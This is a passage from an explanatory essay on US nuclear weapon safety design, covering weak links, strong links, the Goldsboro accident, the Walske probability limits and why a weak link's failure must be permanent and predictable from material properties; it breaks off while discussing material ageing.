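# Weak links in nuclear weapon safety, and whether software can be made to fail in a guaranteed order

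## How nuclear weapons are kept from detonating in an accident

Nuclear weapon safety engineering aims to ensure that a nuclear weapon never detonates unless its government has ordered it to. The weapon must also work when ordered, and this conflicts with the first aim because each added safety device is another part that could fail in war. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem. He is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of US weapons. One answer to the problem is the weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and permanently in an accident. Understanding weak links requires knowing the weapon's other protections, which were developed in response to a design change in the late 1950s and the accidents that followed it.

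In a typical nuclear weapon, chemical high explosive surrounds plutonium or enriched uranium, fissile materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. An electrical firing system sets off the explosive, which compresses the fissile material and starts a runaway chain reaction. A crash or fire can set off the high explosive alone, scattering radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An accident would be far worse if stray energy reached the firing system and made it work as it would in war. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports 32 accidents involving US weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is less reassuring than it sounds because the weapons in many of the early accidents were incapable of a nuclear detonation.

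### From separable to sealed weapons

Early US weapons carried their fissile material in a removable capsule, which crews stored apart from the bomb and inserted late, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Until then, a fire aboard the aircraft could set off the bomb's conventional explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood call these "separables" the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the nuclear material was separate, so safety did not depend on what the fire had done to the wiring.

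Inserting a capsule took time, and as fear of a surprise attack grew, the military wanted weapons that were ready at once. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) adds that capsules exposed workers to more radiation, were hard to keep track of, and required aircrew to perform an operation in flight that could go wrong. No one could insert a capsule into a missile warhead after launch. From the late 1950s the laboratories therefore turned to sealed-pit designs, in which the factory builds the fissile material (the "pit") permanently into the weapon. A sealed weapon is complete during transport, in storage, and in an aircraft crash, so it stays safe only as long as the right kind of energy does not reach its firing system.

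Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) record that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and that an officer told President Eisenhower it "approaches zero". A Sandia study a year later was more guarded, concluding that with weapons kept at high readiness, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

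The new weapons relied on switches that left a gap in the firing circuit, and on sensors that responded to the conditions of delivery, such as acceleration or a change in air pressure. Small motors running on the aircraft's ordinary direct current turned many of the switches. A loose wire or a bored crew member playing with the control could supply the same current.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. It was on airborne alert, the US Air Force's practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air in case of attack. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons.

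One bomb's parachute opened and it landed almost undamaged. The twisting of the aircraft had already pulled out safety pins that the crew would otherwise have pulled from the cockpit. The weapon then went through its normal arming sequence, according to two Sandia reports from February 1961 published by the National Security Archive (2022). Power came on, the sensors and timers operated in turn, and a firing signal went out when the bomb hit the ground. One switch, still set to "safe", stopped the signal. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, said that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

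Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had failed to happen by "the slightest margin of chance". The switch's history supports his reading over the more comforting one, that the switch was there to stop an unintended detonation and did so. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which one of the laboratory's engineers remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. But the engineers in the film also knew of thirty-odd incidents in which a switch of this type had operated inadvertently.

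The other bomb supports him. Its parachute stayed shut, so its arming sequence stopped early, but the impact turned its switch to the "armed" position. The same blow damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the weapon to detonate. A necessary part had broken at a convenient moment, by luck. (Accounts of this bomb conflict. The Defense Department's summary has it breaking apart with no explosion, while a Sandia review of 1987 has its high explosive detonating on impact. That investigators could examine the switch afterwards sits more easily with the first version.)

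*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) notes that accidents may mimic the flight environment, which was the important point for weapon designers. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft passes through the same air pressures as one dropped on purpose. A pressure or acceleration sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so that reading is not evidence that anyone meant to use the weapon.

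In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang notes their designers had not anticipated. Engineers could keep adding such cases to a list, but the next accident might still involve one they had not thought of.

### The Walske criteria

Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material widely and made weapon safety a public matter. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission a memorandum that limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces its wording. The limits apply before the weapon has received the pre-arm signal, an early step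 in deliberate use. In normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and operational conditions in which the weapon must remain reliable, the limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or crash, the weapon need not work but must stay safe, and the limit is one in a million per accident or exposure.

Walske's limit applies to the chance of a detonation per accident, so nobody can meet it by arguing that aircraft seldom crash. Weaver reports that by the late 1960s some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or whether it covered a year or a lifetime. If each of the 32 recorded accidents had involved one weapon that only just met Walske's limit, the chance of at least one detonation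 among them would have been about one in 31,000.

Walske also required that weapons be "one-point safe", meaning that if the high explosive goes off from a single point, as it might when a fragment strikes it, the chance of a nuclear detonation must again be below one in a million. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, lists all three limits as requirements for every US weapon. It counts any nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear detonation.

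### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The limit of one in a million came with no method for meeting it. A new safety group at Sandia found that too few weapons had been in accidents for statistics to be useful, and its tests on burned circuit boards showed that ordinary wiring could not be trusted in a fire. In the years after 1968, the laboratory developed an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which rests on three principles.

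Isolation means keeping energy that could cause a detonation away from the detonation-critical components, the parts without which the weapon cannot detonate. Engineers place these components inside an enclosed space called the exclusion region and surround it with a barrier against electrical and other energy. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but also useless, because some energy has to get in when the weapon is meant to work. The barrier therefore contains a gate called the strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that keeps blocking energy under shock, heat and high voltage and lets it through only when it receives the correct signal.

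Incompatibility means that the signal that operates a strong link should be one an accident is unlikely to produce. Ordinary aircraft current operated the older switches, and a crash can easily send that current to the wrong place. A strong link responds instead to a "unique signal", a fixed sequence made up of two kinds of event. A single wrong event locks the switch in its safe state, which *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares to a wrong turn in a maze with no way back. If accidents produced events at random, like coin tosses, a sequence of twenty would come out right about once in a million tries. In practice, the cable layout and materials make some responses more likely than others, so engineers look for patterns that this bias makes even less likely than pure chance would. The sequence doesn't need to be secret,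 because other devices guard against people who might try to use a weapon without authority.

Inoperability is the predictable inability of a weapon part to function. The old separable weapons were inoperable while the capsule was out, since without it they could not produce a nuclear explosion whatever happened to their wiring. A sealed weapon is always operable, so designers have to make it become inoperable during an accident. They use weak links, which are components essential to detonation that fail permanently before isolation is lost. Wolfgang compares them to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel head around it does. Donnell calls the result "assured safety", meaning that isolation lasts until the weapon has become permanently inoperable.

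### Multiplying small probabilities

Even with these principles, no one can show by testing that a single device fails less than once in a million accidents. Wolfgang estimates that the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons would need. The usual statistical rule requires even more tests, about three million without a failure, for 95 per cent confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about three thousand.

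So designers use two safety subsystems, each good to one in a thousand, and arrange them so that both must fail before energy can reach the detonation-critical components. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the first subsystem's failure doesn't affect the second, the chance that the second also fails is one in a thousand, and the chance that both fail is one in a million. A third subsystem of the same quality lowers the figure to one in a billion, the limit for normal environments. Designers assume that one of the three may fail in an accident, so they rely on the other two.

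The result depends on that last term. If whatever defeats the first subsystem also defeats the second one time in ten, the product is one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than the limit, even though each subsystem alone is as good as before. In *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, Brewer (2009) calls the multiplication mathematically expedient and warns that it requires great confidence that the parts are independent. He also lists overestimating that independence among the common biases of human judgement.

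Designers try to make the subsystems fail independently by giving the two strong links different mechanisms and signals and, where they can, separating them with distance or a barrier. But the textbook examples of independence are coins and dice, which have fixed rules and plentiful data. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) argues that where data are sparse, engineers have to judge whether two failures are independent and support that judgement with physical reasons. The figure of one in a million is therefore inferred from an argument about how the parts behave, not from an observed frequency.

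Fire is the hardest case for that argument. Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a fallen power line touches a weapon. Both strong links are intact, so the current cannot pass them and the weapon meets the limit. If there is also a fuel fire, both links heat up together, and after a while neither can be credited with a failure chance of only one in a thousand. The level of protection becomes, in his words, "unknown but lesser". Using different mechanisms and signals for the two links does not help much when the metal of both is softening. According to Weaver, fires of jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common that weapons meet, and even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in them. A thicker barrier would last longer, but no barrier survives every fire. Once it fails, the weapon is safe only if something inside the exclusion region has already stopped working.

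## What a weak link is and why it must fail for good

Engineers at Sandia developed the concept of the weak link in 1969, together with the strong link and the exclusion region. Stevens, who led that work, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that his staff had been reading safety analyses that gave probabilities such as one in a hundred billion, although nobody had the data to support them. He wanted designers to put the safety parts on a table, say how each would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to challenge them. Sandia's later papers define the terms needed to make such claims precise.

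### Sandia's definitions

Inoperability has to be predictable, by which Donnell means "certain to happen based on knowledge and experience". That excludes lucky breakage, such as the damage to the switch contacts in one of the Goldsboro bombs.

Only some of the parts a weapon uses when it works as intended are detonation-critical, meaning that the weapon cannot detonate without them. If an accident can supply a substitute for a part, or send energy around it, the weapon could still detonate without that part.

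A weak link is a detonation-critical component that fails predictably and irreversibly in specific abnormal environments, because of a basic physical or chemical property such as a melting point. Plummer and Greenwood trace the name to the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A part that always melts in a fire may come through a crash unharmed, so a weak link is defined for specific environments. According to Weaver, a weapon built on Sandia's principles typically has at least one weak link for heat, and the approach encourages others that fail under impact or crushing.

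Donnell's definition of the part does not mention the barrier around it. The order of failure comes in with assured safety, which is a condition on time. At every moment of an accident, either isolation still holds or at least one detonation-critical component is already permanently dead. Let t_W be the time at which the weak link fails for good, and t_S the time at which isolation fails. If isolation fails at all, assured safety requires that

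t_W < t_S

A mild accident may end before either part fails, so isolation holds throughout. A severe one may ruin both parts, but the weapon is still safe if the weak link failed first. The inequality contains no term for the heat of the fire or the speed of the crash, which is why Donnell can describe assured safety as protection "regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios the designers never considered. Showing that a real weapon achieves this aim requires evidence that the weak link fails first in untested accidents as well as tested ones.

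### The four possible states

In the table below, the strong links count as failed only when they can no longer keep energy out of the exclusion region. Designers intend a damaged strong link to stay shut, and one that has jammed shut still blocks energy.

| | Weak link still works | Weak link has failed permanently |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong links intact** | Safe. Energy cannot get in. | Safe. Energy cannot get in, and the weapon could not use it. |
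| **Strong links failed** | Loss of assured safety. A detonation is possible but need not follow. | Safe from nuclear detonation. Energy may get in, but the weapon cannot use it. |

A weapon in storage is in the upper left state. So is the weapon in Wolfgang's example of a fallen power line, where the current leaves the weak link unharmed and the strong links provide all the protection. A weapon pulled from a fire after some minutes might be in the upper right state, a dud with its strong links intact. One left to burn for hours should end in the lower right state.

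Only the lower left state is dangerous. Even there, a detonation requires energy of the right form to reach the right parts, and many accidents would supply no such energy. Sandia's engineers still treat the state as a failure of the design, because any remaining protection depends on chance, as it did at Goldsboro.

Every sealed weapon starts in the upper left of the table, and a long fire will eventually ruin everything in it. If the weak link fails first, the weapon moves across the table and then down, so it never enters the dangerous state in the lower left. If the strong links fail first, the weapon moves down into that state and stays there until the weak link fails too. That may take only a minute, but a power cable could touch the weapon in that time.

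Wolfgang calls this contest the "thermal race" and compares it to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream is gone long before the lock has softened enough for anyone to doubt it. He adds that the weak link has to fail first in every weapon.

### A capacitor in a fuel fire

The usual example of a weak link is the capacitor in the firing system. A capacitor stores electrical energy on conducting layers separated by an insulator, and it can release that energy much faster than a battery. In deliberate use, the strong links receive their correct signals and let energy into the exclusion region, where it charges the capacitor. The capacitor then discharges into the detonators.

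Suppose the weapon lies in burning jet fuel. Heat soaks inward through the case while the barrier and the strong links still hold. Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers build the capacitor from materials with a relatively low melting temperature, so those materials melt while the steel around them is still sound. The capacitor's layers are then no longer properly separated, so it cannot hold a charge. If the strong links later soften and let current through, there is no sudden discharge and the detonators do not fire. When the fire burns out, the melted material hardens into a lump that still cannot work as a capacitor.

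Assured safety concerns only nuclear detonation. Even after the weak link has failed, the high explosive may still burn or explode in the same fire and scatter plutonium.

The example also assumes that nothing else in the accident can do the capacitor's job. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, tells analysts to consider energy from sources other than the intended one. Designers address those sources through incompatibility, by choosing a form of firing energy that common sources in an accident do not match, and through isolation, by keeping out whatever energy remains. A weak link therefore depends on these two principles even after it has failed, because they keep anything else from doing its job.

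Brewer divides safety features into active ones, which have to do something, such as an air bag that must be triggered, and passive ones, which are safe as built, such as a physical barrier. He classes the weak link as passive, although it doesn't quite fit that definition, since the capacitor has to change before it protects anyone. But it needs no sensor, power supply or decision, because the heat that threatens the strong links also melts the capacitor.

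### Testing the definition on other devices

Sandia's engineers think their principles apply outside weapons. Brewer, in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, proposes them for other fields where a failure could be catastrophic, and *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* applies them to the control of a gas furnace. Ordinary devices are also useful for checking what the definition includes.

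A household fuse contains a thin wire that melts when too much current heats it. The appliance cannot run without that wire, which fails predictably and doesn't rejoin when it cools. The wire is meant to melt before the insulation on the cable in the wall overheats. "Permanent" has to mean that nothing in the accident can undo the failure, since a person can replace a fuse afterward, just as a technician could replace a melted capacitor. By that definition a fuse is a weak link, but only against excess current. A house fire with another cause may leave the fuse intact.

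(Sandia turned to real fuses in the early 1970s. Stevens recounts that a test had sent heavy current through a circuit board from a new weapon, charring the board and creating conducting paths between its circuits. The laboratory recalled the few units already built and added fuses to stop such currents. That protects the wiring, as a fuse at home does. Whether a fuse of this kind would also be a weapon's weak link depends on whether the weapon could still detonate after the fuse had blown.)

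A circuit breaker does the fuse's job with a switch that springs open, and someone can reset it by pushing a lever. It cannot serve as a weak link because a crash could also push the lever. At Goldsboro, the impact turned one bomb's switch to "armed". Brewer does allow for reversible inoperability, in which a feature keeps the weapon from working until someone deliberately restores it, but he requires that no unintended energy or signal be able to do so. An ordinary breaker does not meet this requirement. Brewer reserves the name "weak link" for features that disable the weapon irreversibly.

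The pressure-relief disc is harder to classify. It is a thin metal membrane in the wall of a boiler or chemical tank that bursts at a set pressure, well before the tank would, and stays open. If the danger is an explosion, the disc is a good weak link, because a tank with a hole in it cannot build up enough pressure to explode. But if the tank holds a poisonous gas and the danger is a leak, the same disc causes the leak when it bursts. Whether a part is a weak link therefore depends on which event the designer wants to prevent.

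A strong link that locks after a wrong signal permanently stops the weapon from working as intended, as a failed weak link does, but it strengthens isolation by disabling only the gate. The capacitor and detonators behind the gate still work, and they stay harmless only while the gate and the rest of the barrier keep energy away from them. In a long fire, the locked mechanism softens along with everything else, which puts the weapon in the lower left of the table. Wolfgang places both strong and weak links on the path that an intended firing signal must follow, so being necessary for intended use is not enough to make a part detonation-critical.

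Strong links and weak links differ in function, and a single mechanism can contain both. Plummer and Greenwood describe a strong link that provides isolation by holding a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge. The pellet is also the weak link for heat, because the detonation cannot reach the main charge without it.

Some parts fail early and permanently without making the weapon safe. A weapon's own battery might be the first part to die in a fire, but a fallen power line could then supply power in its place. Similarly, if a sensor burns out, damaged wiring could send current past it. Normal operation requires both parts, but a detonation could in principle happen without them, so failing early is not enough to make either one a weak link.

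Soon after Stevens took over the safety work, he also considered a built-in mechanism that would set off the high explosive in a severe accident, which was certain to make the weapon inoperable. The explosion would have scattered plutonium, so he asked a small task group how much risk of that the public might accept in return for assured safety. The group concluded that the requirement would have to be so strict that designers could not work within the constraints. A melting capacitor disables the weapon without adding an explosion.

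### If the part recovers when it cools

Many parts stop working when hot and start again when they cool. For example, an electronic circuit can drift out of its working range and come back, and a thermostat opens a contact at one temperature and closes it at a lower one. Such a part might fail at the right moment in a fire and still leave the weapon dangerous, because it could work again after cooling.

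In a fire, a part of this kind might stop working after ten minutes and the strong links might fail after forty. The order of failure is correct, and at the fortieth minute the weapon is safe. The fire goes out after an hour. Half an hour later the part has cooled and works again, but the strong links are still ruined because softened metal does not return to its old shape. The weapon has moved from the lower right of the table to the lower left. It now lies in wreckage with no working barrier as firefighters and recovery crews approach with vehicles, tools and electrical equipment.

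Donnell warns that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, and that designers should assume they may come in the worst possible order. For a weak link that recovers, that order is heat, then cooling, then electricity, and an analysis that stops when the fire goes out would miss it.

Permanence also simplifies what engineers have to show. If the weak link's failure is permanent, they only have to show that it happens before the strong links fail (t_W < t_S), because nothing that happens after t_W can make the weapon work again. If the weak link can recover, the inequality no longer guarantees safety. Engineers would have to know the condition of both the weak link and the strong links at every later moment, perhaps for days, in an accident whose course nobody can predict.

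Early designers relied on much less dependable changes. Plummer and Greenwood report that engineers in the 1950s assumed soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. But melted solder is still metal, so it can flow elsewhere, harden and conduct again. Plummer and Greenwood object that these engineers were expecting the accident to "manufacture" a safety device from melted solder and charred insulation.

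Permanent failure is not sufficient either. Stevens recounts that in Sandia's tests between 1969 and 1972, heat charred the plastic insulation around electrical parts into material that conducted electricity, even after it cooled. This permanently connected circuits that should have stayed separate. A weak link has to end up permanently in a state that prevents detonation, so designers must choose the right material as well as the right part.

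### What a weak link costs in reliability

A part that can disable a weapon in an accident can also disable it in war, which is a direct example of the "Always/Never" problem.

Stevens reports that an early committee on weapon reliability set a goal of no more than one failure in a hundred uses, whereas Walske's limit on detonation in an accident is one in a million. Safety devices can quickly use up the allowance for failures in use. A switch that fails to close once in a thousand uses takes a tenth of it, so ten such switches would leave nothing for the rest of the weapon.

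The armed services made this objection a decade before anyone proposed a weak link. In 1958 Sandia wanted to add switches to a missile warhead to keep its arming circuits open until the switches sensed the motion of flight. The aim was to protect against mistakes by friendly troops handling the warhead on the ground. Weaver summarises the Army's reply as a complaint that another switch would hurt reliability. Stevens, a project engineer on the warhead, is more specific. The switches were to close during re-entry into the atmosphere, when separate arming equipment that an Army arsenal was building also had to work. The Army's project officer argued that any gain in safety would come at the risk of interfering with that equipment at the critical time.

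Sandia's engineers did not dispute the point. The missile programme was urgent after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, so they turned the switches around to respond to the acceleration of launch instead, well before re-entry. An Air Force safety group endorsed the idea. Stevens writes that the Army never accepted that the switches were necessary.

The services had some evidence for their view. Stevens also describes one of the first mechanical safing devices, which a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had designed in haste. Tests on stockpiled weapons later found a serious flaw. The device's sliding metal surfaces met more resistance in the weapon's oxygen-free interior than in the open air where engineers had tested them, and the motor was too weak to overcome it. The repair was expensive, and the Navy "did not soon forgive the errors".

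Both disputes concerned mechanisms that have to move before the weapon can work. The objection applies less to a weak link, because the weapon needs a capacitor anyway, and making it from a material that melts early adds no part to the firing sequence. In deliberate use, the weak link only has to stay intact.

The designers' main reply to the worry about reliability is that a weak link has to stay intact only in normal environments. Wolfgang points out that the military no longer requires a weapon to work once it has been in an accident. A capacitor that survives every normal environment and fails only in a fire therefore does not reduce the reliability the military asked for. This is a strong reply, but it rests on a decision about priorities that engineering cannot settle. A commander whose base was burning during a war might well prefer a scorched weapon that still worked, though classing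 the fire as an abnormal environment already puts safety ahead of that preference.

Brewer adds the design rule that safety functions and reliability functions should have separate causes of failure. In his example, several small parts of a strong link could break and stop the weapon from working without affecting the shutter that blocks stray energy. He argues that this separation can also make designs simpler. The rule suits strong links better than weak links, because in a weak link such as a capacitor, the same material has to stay solid for reliability and melt for safety, so a designer can't give the two functions separate causes of failure.

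Weaver notes that through the 1970s and 1980s, safety improvements that engineers considered urgent routinely waited years or even decades for military approval and money from Congress. In 1990, only half of the weapons in the US stockpile had the full set of protections. Cost was a large part of the reason, because almost every weapon of the 1970s would have needed some alteration.

The "always" and "never" requirements conflict over the temperature at which the weak link should fail. The capacitor's melting point must be high enough for it to survive the hottest conditions in which the weapon still has to work, or a hot day could produce a dud. It must also be well below the temperature at which the strong links might begin to let energy through, or they may fail first.

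## Why the failure must be predictable from the material itself

To choose the right melting point for a weak link, designers need to know more than how the part usually behaves in a fire. Suppose that in 95 fires out of 100, a soldered joint melts and breaks the firing circuit before the strong links give way. In the other five, the circuit would still be intact when the strong links gave way. That 5% failure rate is fifty times the one in a thousand that designers allow for a safety subsystem. The 95 would also apply only to fires like those tested. The count might be quite different if the weapon came to rest upside down or another wire lay beneath the joint.

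### What engineers assumed in the 1950s

Engineers of the 1950s kept stray current away from critical circuits mainly by leaving space. Plummer and Greenwood describe generous gaps between the conducting paths on circuit boards, and critical cables kept apart from one another. The engineers also relied on soldered joints to melt open in a fire. They assumed that a "fault to ground", a short circuit to the weapon's metal frame, would make the weapon a dud by giving the current an easier path than the one through the firing system.

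Solder melts at a low temperature and a short circuit diverts current, so both ideas had some merit. But melted solder can reconnect a circuit, and Donnell notes that some shorts lead to other faults that spread and leave the weapon in a more dangerous state.

Analysts nevertheless used these assumptions to build large tables of probabilities, and later computer models and fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to a detonation). Plummer and Greenwood object that the calculations became more sophisticated while some of the assumptions had no technical basis. The models also treated one kind of stress at a time, though a crash may combine several.

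Around 1969 Stevens and his staff tried to find out how large a complete analysis would be. Weapon circuits were secret, so they drew an unclassified circuit for an imaginary electric stove, with switching functions typical of early weapons, and called the project HOTPOINT. They ran it through a program that traced the ways the circuit could malfunction and become unsafe. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer indicated far more failure paths than anyone could examine. Stevens calls this the convincing event. His group stopped asking how a system would behave in a fire and began asking whether it would behave "in the way we have predicted beforehand".

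### The burned boards

Between 1969 and 1972 the safety group and Sandia's materials specialists heated the materials used in weapon electronics to see how the materials behaved. They hoped to produce a handbook in which designers could look up how any component would respond to an accident, as they already could for normal conditions. Stevens later called this goal naive. For two years the teams tested bare materials, such as the plastic coatings on copper wire, then moved on to circuit boards encased in protective plastic, as in a weapon.

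The handbook was impossible to write because charred plastic conducts electricity. A graph in Stevens's history shows that typical insulation loses resistance as it heats up without oxygen. Within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, short circuits were to be expected in every combination of board and plastic that the teams tested. After such a fire, a circuit diagram no longer reliably showed which points were connected.

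The tests are also relevant to the assumption about faults to ground. In the test that led Sandia to recall one new weapon, the current that ruined the board flowed through a ground circuit, as it would in such a fault.

Sandia showed the damaged hardware to its own managers and visiting defence officials in what Weaver calls a "burned board room". He says visitors learned that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, that boards could melt and short to other places, and that an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. Pfeiffer's freedom-of-information request, *Burned Board Briefing Nuclear Weapon Safety*, asked the US nuclear weapons agency for records of the briefings, but the agency found none. The story of the room therefore depends on later accounts. The tests are better documented, since Stevens reproduces photographs of one board before and after its test.

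Stevens dates the idea of weak links, strong links and the exclusion region to the middle of 1969, when the tests had barely begun, and says the evidence from the boards was sufficient only by early 1972. Weaver gives a simpler order of events, in which the tests shocked the engineers and a new approach followed within two years. The hopelessly large number of failure paths seems to have prompted the idea, and the evidence from the boards then showed how badly weapons needed it.

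They also changed how officials treated calculated risks. In 1972 a safety committee found that the Army's design for an antiballistic missile system would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army appealed to Walske and showed him a very small calculated probability. Walske asked whether anyone could support the figure. Nobody spoke until Stevens said it might be valid for normal environments, but that Sandia's research suggested the hardware would respond unpredictably in an accident. Stevens knew but did not mention that the Army had used a computer program written by a former member of a Sandia reliability group that dealt only with normal environments.

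### What "predictable" means

Sandia requires a predictable failure to be "certain to happen," a standard no one can fully meet if it is taken literally. Brewer concedes in a footnote that in practice people take "certain" to mean a high degree of confidence. Sandia also requires the evidence to have five attributes, which make the definition more useful. The table applies them to the melting capacitor and to the soldered joint of the 1950s.

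| Attribute | What it requires | Capacitor that melts | Soldered joint that melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Engineers can name the property that matters | The melting temperature of its materials | The melting temperature, and also where the liquid runs |
| Analysable | Existing methods can deal with it | Heat-flow calculations estimate when it melts | No method can trace drops of metal through unknown wreckage |
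| Testable | Experiments can demonstrate it | Heat a sample and see whether it still holds a charge | Each result applies to one layout and one position |
| Controllable | The factory can reproduce it | Use the same materials every time | The factory controls the solder but not the position of the wreck |
| Verifiable | Measurements can show that the part meets its requirement | Measure samples from each batch | Only the melting temperature can be measured in advance |

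Sandia calls the basic properties on which a weak link relies "first principles of physics and chemistry". Donnell's examples are melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. Ekman writes in *A thematic approach to system safety* that Sandia adopted such principles after realising that standard engineering practice did not give enough assurance for nuclear weapons.

Solder shows that it is not enough for the process to start from a first principle. Solder has a definite melting point, and charring is regular enough that Stevens could graph it, but the effect of either change on the circuit was unpredictable. A weak link needs a material whose change is enough by itself to stop the weapon from working, wherever the melted material goes. The capacitor comes close because the materials that melt are the ones that keep its layers apart.

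### The argument for relying on materials

Nobody can list in advance every accident a weapon might meet, or run enough destructive tests to show statistically that it would stay safe even in the accidents they can list. For a weapon to be safe in every accident, its safety must therefore follow from a property that it keeps in all of them, and the obvious candidates are properties of materials.

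There is strong evidence that no list can cover every possible accident. Weaver describes a fire in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming in 2008 that nobody noticed for five days. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen, fresh air was not circulating, and the power had been interrupted. A flammable shotgun case stood nearby, and there was a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables. The warhead was undamaged, but it is hard to imagine a designer listing that combination in advance. Brewer says more generally that people are bad at thinking of ways things may fail and at estimating the probabilities of those they do think of.

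The incident was still a fire, and fire had been on every designer's list for decades. Accident scenarios are countless, but they produce only a few kinds of stress, such as heat, impact, crushing and electricity. A material that melts at a given temperature melts whether the heat comes from jet fuel or a shotgun case. The argument therefore works only if designers have listed the kinds of stress correctly, but they need not list every scenario. Walske's limit applies to the abnormal environments described in an official document for each weapon, so the US government did expect someone to draw up a list. A stress missing from that list might leave every weak link intact.

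The premise about testing follows from simple arithmetic. If a subsystem fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000 and n = 693, this comes to one half. A subsystem that only just missed its requirement would therefore pass about 700 tests without a failure half the time, so such a record gives only 50 per cent confidence. Brewer gives the same figure in his slides on weapon design and adds that it covers one subsystem under one set of conditions. Five temperatures, five durations, five positions and five degrees of crushing make 625 combinations, and testing them all would take more than 430,000 subsystems.

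Donnell also gives practical reasons. Destructive tests are prohibitively expensive, and no test facility exists for some of the specified conditions. Testing how a part behaves in a fire usually ruins it, so the parts that go into weapons have never been through such a test.

But this premise is weaker for a single material than for a whole weapon. A laboratory can cheaply melt many samples of plastic and record the temperature at which each one melts, not just whether it melts. Twenty passes in twenty tests leave open a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if all twenty samples melt within two degrees of one another, and the strong links hold to a temperature hundreds of degrees higher, then a late failure would need a cause other than ordinary variation between samples, such as the wrong material or heat not reaching it. A few samples are informative about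 the rest because the melting temperature depends on what the material is made of. Testing therefore remains essential to Sandia's approach, but its main use is to confirm a physical explanation and to calibrate computer models, which Weaver says now cover whole weapons as well as single components.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Even if lists and test counts cannot establish safety, it does not follow that material properties can. A part melts only when heat reaches it, and a fire that heats one side of a weapon may reach the strong links first. Melting also takes time, and a capacitor that would melt in a fire may still work after a crash without one. The capacitor's melting temperature is the same in every accident, but it provides protection only if the capacitor gets hot enough soon enough.

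Brewer distinguishes three levels of safety to account for this gap. In the ideal design, first principles alone ensure the right order of failure at every level of every relevant environment. "Assured" safety is the best that current knowledge and technology can achieve, and the weapon's response is sufficiently predictable. "Asserted" safety is what a particular weapon actually has, with any exceptions noted, after designers have weighed safety against reliability, security, money and time. His slides list the basis for asserted safety as design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Sandia's executives make the assertion after hearing from the designers and from a separately funded team whose job is to challenge them. With the argument from materials, these people have something definite to dispute, which they did not have with the old probability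 tables, but they still need to use judgement.

### Ageing and manufacturing error

The melting point in a handbook is for a pure or standard material, and the part in a weapon may differ from it. A supplier may deliver the wrong batch, or a plastic may change chemically over the weapon's lifetime, which Wolfgang says could be thirty years or more. Weaver warns that manufacturing flaws may still be found in weapons that experts now consider safe. Brewer expects a weapon's actual safety to change as the weapon ages.

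Donnell says safety must be built in, because there is little opportunity to check it once the weapon is finished. Designers identify every feature that is critical to nuclear safety and give it a special designation. Any later change to its design goes through stricter control, which should catch a well-meant substitution of one material for another. The factory also checks the materials and the process more strictly. Throughout the weapon's life, engineers test samples from the stockpile, some of them to destruction.

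Old parts can be informative. In *A Microstructural Analysis of Solder Joints* (1997), Vianco and Rejent examined joints from the electronics of dismantled weapons, which had aged in real service. For newer materials, engineers have to speed ageing up. *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020) covers the usual method, which relies on the Arrhenius equation for the rate k of a chemical reaction:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

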